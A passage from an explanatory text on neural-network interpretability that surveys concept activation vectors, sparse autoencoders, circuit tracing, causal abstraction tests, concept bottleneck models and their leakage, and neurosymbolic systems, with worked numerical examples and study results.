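Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image recogniser, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed.

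### Captions as a known cause

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they could check what the network relied on. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on photographs without them. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers, whether they relied on the picture or the caption varied with how often the captions were wrong. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

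Fifty people looked at heat maps of the same networks and judged whether the picture or the caption was more important. They were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence for TCAV because it does not depend on whether the explanation looks convincing. But a caption is easy to tell apart from a picture, while "hooked" and "yellow" are much harder to separate because they occur on the same beak.

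TCAV helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. In mild cases, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

### How the examples affect the direction

In the two-neuron example, suppose the first neuron responds to hooked shapes and the second to open sea. The photographs of hooked beaks mostly showed seabirds, so v points more towards the sea than towards hooks. If they had shown parrots and eagles on land instead, the averages might have been 4 and 1 rather than 4 and 5, and v would have been (1, 0). The second albatross photograph would then have had a sensitivity of 0.5 instead of −0.5, reversing the explanation even though the network and the name of the concept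 stayed the same.

Differences of this kind occur in real networks. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares vectors for 32 concepts, each learned from two different collections of labelled images using the same network. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity between a concept's two vectors was 0.078. For "bag" it was 0.006, and even for "ceiling" it was only 0.267. Yet the vectors generally detected their concept well in the collection they came from, so a classifier's accuracy does not show that it has found the network's own version of the concept.

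Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in content between the collections are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of one collection and 0.5 per cent of the other. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

They also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If the network cannot reliably detect screen doors, it probably does not recognise bathrooms by detecting screen doors first.

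The random photographs are another source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a researcher may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs. To their surprise, the variance of the score often stopped falling as N grew.

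Wenkmann and Garreau propose that some photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that even a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign. If 20 of 100 albatross photographs are like this and flip together, the score changes by 0.2, however precise the vector is. They recommend splitting the random photographs into several smaller runs and averaging the scores. This makes the score more stable but does not correct a bias in the concept photographs, which are the same in every run. If those photographs all show seabirds, the average will be stable but will measure a mixture of hooks and sea.

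Concept vectors can point in different directions in different layers, overlap with the vectors for related concepts, and depend on where in the picture the concept appears. A generator that uses them should therefore report which examples and which layer it used.

Even accurate concepts do not necessarily help people. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72 per cent of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but only 57 per cent when it used 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the model's output correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only example images. Given how much the results varied between participants, this difference amounts to little or no advantage.

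### Chess concepts without names

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of, but a network might also use variables for which no word exists. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

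Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations in the better and the worse continuation. The search for v also kept the number of neurons it uses as small as possible. The direction v represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternative does not. A matching search with the inequality reversed found things that the plan avoids.

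Most of these directions were of no use, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, they checked whether another program could learn the concept each one represented. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version, trained it on positions illustrating the concept, and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second stage removed concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could. These made up 27.1 per cent of the remainder, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

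Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

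Together, they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of the opponent's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen for a long-term advantage, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move.

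The study is small, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A control group of grandmasters could have ruled this out, but there was none. When Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to a program, they also trained a copy of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copy learned much less. The evidence that students learned specific concepts is therefore stronger for the programs than for the grandmasters.

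The method does not describe concepts in words. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, but they admit that this may not capture it. Weld and Bansal had expected that an explainer would sometimes have to invent a term or show an example, and here examples partly took the place of a name. The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is what an explanation should achieve, but they could not have explained the concept to someone else in a sentence.

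### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. It learns the list from the activations alone, without examples of a concept or pairs of good and bad plans. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to decades of research on sparse coding and note that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

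For an activation vector a, the autoencoder calculates a strength fᵢ for every feature on its list. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, and the sum of fᵢdᵢ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a. Training adjusts the strengths and the directions to minimise

‖a − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small if the listed features account for the activations. The second term adds up the strengths, which are never negative, so it penalises using many features at once. A higher λ gives shorter descriptions and larger errors. Each direction usually has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the program could avoid the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and the directions enormous, without using fewer features.

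In the earlier example, two neurons store five features, A to E, as arrows 72° apart. When only A is on, the neurons output (1, 0). The table compares several descriptions of that activation, with λ = 0.1.

| Description | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and E, each at 1.62 | 0 | 3.24 | 0.324 |
| A at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |

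B and E reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty makes their objective values more than three times A's. Minimizing the objective therefore identifies the feature that was on, but slightly understates its strength, because lowering the strength from 1 to 0.95 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

The same objective gives the wrong answer when A and C are on together. Their arrows add up to exactly what the neurons would output for B at a strength of 0.62. The penalty is 0.062 for listing B and 0.2 for listing A and C, so the autoencoder lists B, which is off, and omits A and C, which are on. The objective favors short descriptions, which are correct only if the network's features rarely occur together.

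Neither term refers to the network's output or to human concepts. A person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards from the inputs that activate it, which raises the same difficulties as naming neurons. Someone also has to change the feature to find out whether it affects the output. In 2024, Anthropic greatly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

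The reconstructions leave out a lot, including information the model uses. In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The same year, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When it replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

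### From features to a graph of one decision

A list of active features does not show how they led to the result. A circuit is a set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described a way to draw the circuit behind a language model's answer to a single prompt.

One method starts by building a replacement model, in which features replace the original model's neurons. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. In the version this method uses, a feature can contribute directly to all later layers.

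For a given prompt, the program then makes two adjustments. It freezes the attention pattern, which determines how much information each word takes from earlier words, at the values from the original run. It also adds an error term at every layer to cover the difference between the transcoders' output and the real one, so that the adjusted model gives exactly the same answer as the original. With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

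influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The program draws an arrow for each influence and removes the weak ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arrows in the graph ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from the Texas and "capital" features to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features were therefore a cause of the original answer, and a generator could put this graph into a sentence.

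Many graphs are less clear. Without the error terms, the best replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Removing the weak parts of a graph typically shrank it to about a tenth of its size but lost about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were among the successes.

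The errors also accumulate along a path. Suppose a feature for a hooked beak receives an input of 3, of which 1.8 comes from a feature for a curved edge, 0.6 from a feature for yellow and 0.6 from an uninterpreted error term. Features then account for 80 per cent of its input. If the same is true at each of four steps, only 41 per cent (0.8⁴) of the influence on the label can be traced back to the photograph through features alone.

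Freezing attention leaves out another part of the explanation. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. For some questions, that missing part may be the main cause.

According to Anthropic's 2025 summary of the work, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words. An engineer investigating a serious failure might spend that long, but a bank that refuses thousands of loans a day could not assign someone to read a graph for each refusal. A language model could summarize the graphs, but someone would have to check that its summaries match them.

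### Testing a proposed model by copying its variables

A researcher can propose an explanation of a network and test it, rather than reading one directly from the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A higher-level model is a causal abstraction of a network if a map links the model's variables to the network's activations so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as the matching change to the activations.

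Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher proposes that it first calculates S = x + y and then adds z, and she believes that a certain group of neurons stores S. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6), where S should be 9, and records those neurons. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values:

```
run to copy from    (4, 5, 6)    S = 4 + 5 = 9
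run to change       (1, 2, 3)    S = 3, replaced by 9
predicted output                 9 + 3 = 12
```

Without the change, the output would be 6. If it becomes 12, the network has behaved as her model predicts. This test is called an interchange intervention, and the share of these tests in which the network gives the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

One successful test does not prove much. The table shows what would happen if the neurons stored something else and the network calculated the rest of the sum elsewhere.

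| What the neurons store | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

The first copy cannot distinguish between the three possible pairs, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), but the second copy can. A researcher therefore needs many tests, chosen so that rival models predict different outputs.

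For the bird classifier, she could copy the supposed state of "beak shape" from a photograph of a straight-beaked grebe into a run on the albatross. The higher-level model would predict the label for a bird with a straight beak and the albatross's other features. This tests a named variable's faithfulness more directly than a concept vector does, because it sets the variable to a value from a real photograph.

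### Several models that pass the same tests

Now suppose the network stores x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them in a single step. The researcher maps S to the neurons for x and y. Copying both values from (4, 6, 9) into (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as her model predicts, and her model will pass every other test too. A colleague who proposes that the network adds y and z first can map his variable to the neurons for y and z, and his model also passes every test. Both models pass even though they propose different orders of addition and the network uses neither.

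In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, including ones trained on simple logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests on the same network. Larger networks have more possible circuits, so there is little reason to expect this ambiguity to disappear in them.

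Redundancy is one reason different circuits can reproduce the same output. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the label "albatross", a circuit with just one of them reproduces the label, whichever neuron it contains. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the label, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from a language model, using different random starting weights, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features in a large one reappeared in another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues conclude from other work, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), that such features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

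### Maps that do the work themselves

The tests become easier to pass as the map becomes more flexible. In the example, each variable corresponded to a group of neurons that the researcher copied as a whole. Many studies instead allow linear maps, in which a variable can be a weighted sum of activations, because features may lie along directions that do not match single neurons. The most permissive choice is to allow any reversible function of the activations. The program applies the function, replaces one of the resulting numbers, and reverses the function to turn the numbers back into activations.

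For example, this allows an absurd model in which the network first multiplies x by y to get Q, and later calculates Q/y + y + z. Its output is correct as long as y is not 0, but the actual network contains no multiplication. The map can convert the three neurons' values (x, y, z) into (xy, y, z). In the run on (4, 6, 9), Q is 24. Copying it into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives (24, 2, 3), which the map converts back into x = 24/2 = 12, y = 2 and z = 3. The network then outputs 12 + 2 + 3 = 17, which matches the absurd model's prediction of 24/2 + 2 + 3.

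The model passes every test of this kind because the map does the multiplication and division. The next table includes another odd proposal, in which the network calculates D = x − y and then D + 2y + z.

| Proposed variable | Groups of whole neurons | Linear maps | Any reversible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = x + y | passes | passes | passes |
| D = x − y | fails | passes | passes |
| Q = xy | fails | fails | passes |

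Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences where the model has to work out who received something. These models cannot do the task, but their interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent with sufficiently flexible maps, so a perfect score could come entirely from the map.

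### What limits on the map restore

The usual reply is that a match is informative about the network if the map is too simple to solve the task itself. With linear maps, the multiplication model fails to match, which shows that the network does not store xy along a direction. Sutter and colleagues accept that causal abstraction can be informative, but only when combined with an assumption about how networks encode information.

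The linearity assumption then needs its own evidence. Schut and colleagues call it a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may have overlooked concepts that AlphaZero stores in other ways. If a test with linear maps fails, the network may not use the variable, or may store it in a form that the map cannot reach. A successful test is not conclusive either, since x − y also passes.

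A control experiment can show how much of the score comes from the map. The researcher fits the same kind of map to the same network with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for heat maps. If the map scores 98 per cent on the trained network and 97 per cent on the random one, the researcher learns almost nothing about training from the result. If it scores 40 per cent on the random network, the map alone cannot account for the match on the trained one. Testing the map on inputs not used to fit it would also show whether it had merely memorised the right answers.

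### Arguments from 2026 about valid inferences

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers often draw conclusions their experiments do not support, and that neuroscientists faced the same problem. They distinguish several claims that each need separate evidence.

If a classifier can read a property from a network's activations, the information is present, but later layers may not use it, since networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. If changing the information changes the output, the component that holds it matters, but several accounts of what the component does may fit that result. To choose between them, a researcher has to state in advance what operation the component performs and predict which quantities should change and which should not. In a network that adds x, y and z, for example, if certain neurons store x + y, overwriting them should change the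 total but not the network's copy of z.

Finding out how components relate to each other takes separate experiments. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When the researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover by the end of the delay. Each half could apparently maintain the plan and restore the other. The same design would reveal two redundant neurons in the bird classifier, since removing both would change the label even though removing either one does not. Language models can also partly compensate for removed components, so the effect of removing one component may understate its usual role.

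They also propose treating the level of description as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across networks. According to work they cite, individual features can vary between autoencoders while the larger spaces those features occupy are reproducible. In some language models, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while its components changed. An explanation in terms of the algorithm might then be justified even if no particular list of features is.

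These principles would rule out many weak explanations, but Hu and colleagues do not claim that only one would remain. The model that adds x and y first and the model that adds y and z first would both pass any test on the three-neuron network that allows each model its own map.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a user asks what the output would have been with x = 4 instead of 1, both models give the correct output, 9, so an explanation generator could use either. But an engineer who wants to find and correct the step that adds x and y can't do so, because the network has no such step.

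## Building a higher-level model into or beside the network

Researchers can make a network use named variables from the start, instead of searching for them after training. They can also leave the network as it is and build a second model with named variables next to it.

### The concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model is a network that must first predict named concepts and then decide from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any classifier into one. They resized one layer so that it had exactly one neuron per concept, and added a penalty for wrong concept predictions:

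loss = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_concept(g_j(x), c_j)

The first part of the network, g, turns a photograph x into concept scores, and the second part, f, turns those scores into a species label. The correct species is y, and c_j is 1 if the bird has concept j and 0 if not. A common choice for each penalty is −log of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. If the beak is hooked, a score of 0.9 for that concept gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61. The number λ sets how much concept errors count relative to species errors.

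Suppose g gives the albatross photograph scores of 0.9 for "hooked beak", 0.8 for "white neck" and 0.7 for "black back", and f computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species.

| Concept | Score | Albatross weight | Added to albatross | Grebe weight | Added to grebe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| White neck | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Black back | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
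| Total | | | 3.3 | | 1.4 |

A generator can fill a template from this table: "This is a Laysan albatross because it has a hooked beak, a white neck and a black back, and the beak counted most." It can also test what the label would have been without the hooked beak by setting the beak score to 0 and running f again. The albatross score falls to 1.5 and the grebe score rises to 2.3, so the generator can add: "Without the hooked beak, the label would have been western grebe." It doesn't need to redraw the photograph or search for a direction in the activations.

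Both sentences are faithful to f because they describe its arithmetic, but to the whole network only if the number labeled "hooked beak" depends on whether the beak is hooked.

### Accuracy and human corrections

Koh and colleagues used the same bird photographs as Hendricks and colleagues, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. They compared models trained in three ways with an ordinary network.

| Training | What f learns from | Species accuracy |
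|---|---|---|
| Independent | the correct concept values | 76.0% |
| Sequential | the scores of a finished g | 75.7% |
| Joint | the scores of g, while both parts train together | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 82.5% |

The concept scores were right about 97 per cent of the time. Linear classifiers trained to read the concepts out of the ordinary network, as with concept vectors, were right about 91 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that known concepts are easier to build in than to find afterwards.

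A bottleneck also lets a person correct the network. If a birdwatcher sees that the beak is straight, she can overwrite the score and rerun f. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in values from the dataset, one group of related concepts at a time (all the wing colours, for example). Accuracy on the birds rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. On knee X-rays, where the network grades arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

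The bird result is optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and the "correct" values describe the species instead of the individual bird. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". Correcting many concepts therefore comes close to giving the network the species label.

Corrections can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues set λ too low on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, evidently because the numbers in the bottleneck no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

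### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose the network gives hooked beaks a score of 0.9 over the sea and 0.7 over land. A reader would take both scores to mean "hooked", but if the concept has a weight of 2 in the albatross score, the sea adds 0.4 to that score. The explanation includes the beak but omits the sea, even though f received only concept scores.

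Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the network's representation of it and Y the label, information about the label has leaked when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A representation can also leak information about other concepts.

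Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. A predictor given the true value of one X-ray concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained networks with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single number in their bottleneck must therefore have held much more information than the value of the concept it was named after.

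Joint training encourages this, because it also adjusts g to reduce f's errors. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when g never received the final labels. They trained g on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the correct concept labels could not distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only g's two scores told them apart with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A score reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. A 9 may lie closer to "is 4" than a 0 does, so small differences between scores that all mean "no" can reveal the digit.

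### Attempts to stop leakage

The digit experiment shows that training g first is not a complete remedy. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the network spare neurons for information that the named concepts do not cover. In their test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is positive, the label depends on the third quantity, and a predictor given only the true values of the two concepts has to guess. Such a predictor ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5 per cent of the time. The jointly trained network reached 99.9 per cent, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third quantity. Adding a spare neuron did not reliably move that information out of the two concept scores.

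Another method forces the concept representations to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with x², even though x determines x². With this method, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the representations of the others.

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which would turn both 0.9 and 0.7 into "hooked". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, on tasks where the concepts carried no information about a two-way label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that such "hard" bottlenecks cannot leak by definition, provided g is trained separately.

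That definition is too generous. Eight yes-or-no values allow 256 combinations, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the bird bottleneck has 112 such values. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless random hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the data. Rounding a score removes its fine differences, but it cannot ensure that the network based its score for "hooked beak" on the beak.

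### Bird concepts predicted from the head

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined this problem in the CUB bird dataset. They first tested how well the species could be identified from the concepts alone. Classifiers given an annotator's concept labels for each photograph were right at most 37.5 per cent of the time, while researchers commonly report over 70 per cent for bottleneck models. The annotations are noisy, with one crowdworker per photograph, so 37.5 per cent is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is large.

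The bottleneck models in the audit scored about 95 per cent on the species-wide concept labels used in training, which was a warning sign. Those labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time, because a leg may be hidden or a female may have different plumage. A network that detected only visible traits should therefore score about 82 per cent on them. The models could reach 95 per cent only by recognising the species and filling in its usual traits.

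To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the species from the scores.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
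| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the scores carried roughly as much information about the species as the annotations did. Some of the loss with smaller patches is to be expected, since a patch may be too small to show a shape or pattern. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of patch size.

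Small patches still did not make the concept names accurate. The highest-scoring patch for a head concept lay near the head 80 per cent of the time, but the one for a body concept lay near the body only 18 per cent of the time. The network mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most useful part for recognising a species. When each photograph had its own labels, the figures were 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body. So our albatross explanation could cite a black back that the network had inferred from the face.

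A popular variant, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. Its labels were right 76.9 per cent of the time, but a classifier given only its published concept scores was right 69.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers blurred the part of the image that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the label changed in 19.4 per cent of cases. A user reading the scores would have had little idea why the label changed.

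The results of Saralajew and colleagues cast doubt on human corrections, although they did not test them. If the "black back" score has come to mean "has the face of a black-backed species", f has learned to use it as evidence about the face. A birdwatcher who corrects the score by looking at the back then gives f a number with a different meaning.

### Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost never complete. If an animal classifier has no concept for scales, it cannot reliably recognise reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way. He proposes training networks to also label accurately when a person has supplied all the concepts, and calls leakage benign if it reduces neither accuracy nor the effect of corrections.

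This is a good argument for someone who wants an accurate network that responds properly to corrections, but it helps less with explanation. A network may respond well when someone corrects its beak concept and still base part of its decision on the sea, which the sentence about the beak omits. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But without leakage, any difference between two labels would at least correspond to a difference in the named concepts. With benign leakage, the generator should report that part of the evidence has no name.

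### Prototype networks

A prototype network doesn't require concept labels because it compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2019. For each stored part, or prototype, the network finds the most similar patch in the new photograph, multiplies the similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The explanation shows the matched pairs, such as a beak in the new photograph and a similar beak in a training photograph.

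The pair does not show whether the resemblance lies in the hook, the colour or the background, so the birdwatcher has to name the feature herself, as with a heat map. Saralajew and colleagues also note that a patch's position in the network's internal grid need not match its position in the photograph. In a set of user studies called HIVE, with nearly 1,000 participants, explanations from prototype networks and other methods made people trust even incorrect predictions, and did not help them enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. People's judgments about which parts looked alike also often differed from those of the prototype networks.

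### Networks trained to be sparse

Designers can also make neurons easier to name without choosing the names in advance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active for any token. With so few active at once, each neuron has to specialise. Because the limit applies to the model itself, this method avoids the information lost when a sparse autoencoder, a second network with a similar limit, reconstructs a model's activations.

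GPT-4o-mini read passages that strongly activated a neuron and described them. It then used the description to predict which of 20 other passages also activated the neuron, as half of them did. The share it classified correctly, averaged over 100 neurons, measures how well the descriptions fit the neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 0.500 |
| Ordinary, as good at predicting text as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
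| Ordinary, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The third row shows that the improvement comes mainly from sparsity, not from having more neurons. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the smaller ordinary one. As in the detection test on Qwen, a vague description can still score well.

Most decisions needed relatively few neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 chosen neurons switched off, it kept 95 per cent of that probability. One of the 11 responded to hunger, and forcing its activation to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95 per cent of the probability, with a median of 12. A generator could turn a dozen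 well-described neurons into a sentence or two.

The model has only five layers and a child's vocabulary, so it is unclear whether making a large model this sparse would be practical. It is already useful for checking other methods, because its neurons provide a ground truth to compare against. When Korznikov and colleagues tried to recover those neurons with the tools from the previous section, transcoders came closer than sparse autoencoders (an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47). They also trained a narrower ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, and each neuron in the narrower layer mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Superposition can therefore arise when a network has to compress many features. Cammarata disputes how common it is in networks that nobody compressed on purpose, and this experiment does not settle that question.

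### Neurosymbolic systems

A neurosymbolic system passes the outputs of a neural network to explicit rules. The network might output the symbol "red light", and a rule might require a car to stop at red lights. The generator can then list the symbols and the rules that used them, as MYCIN did.

According to *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced its symbols. Even the hierarchical method of Paul and colleagues, which proves which pixels are enough to determine each symbol, does not label those pixels.

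The symbols may also have the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its training rewards only the right decision, the network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, because both mean "stop". The system then brakes correctly for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason. If engineers later reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, it could drive at a pedestrian.

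Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. In an extreme case, a network receives three images of digits and learns only from the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Every step in its trace would then be valid, even though the network had misread every nonzero digit.

Adding rules can exclude some shortcuts, but several meanings of the symbols may still satisfy the rules. Labelling the symbols directly, as in a concept bottleneck, is a stronger remedy, but it also depends on what the labels describe. In the bird audit, the label "black back" applied to a whole species, so the network could predict it from the bird's face.

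### A symbolic model beside an opaque agent

Sometimes retraining the network is impossible or unwanted. *Bridging the Gap* (2020), by Sreedharan and colleagues, leaves an opaque agent unchanged and builds a symbolic model of its task in the user's vocabulary. The user names some concepts and labels examples of them, and the program trains a classifier for each concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) gives "skeleton on left", "left door closed" and "not on ladder" as examples of such concepts from a game.

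The program then infers each action's preconditions from states in which the action works or fails. Suppose a user asks why the agent did not move left, and the program has the following evidence.

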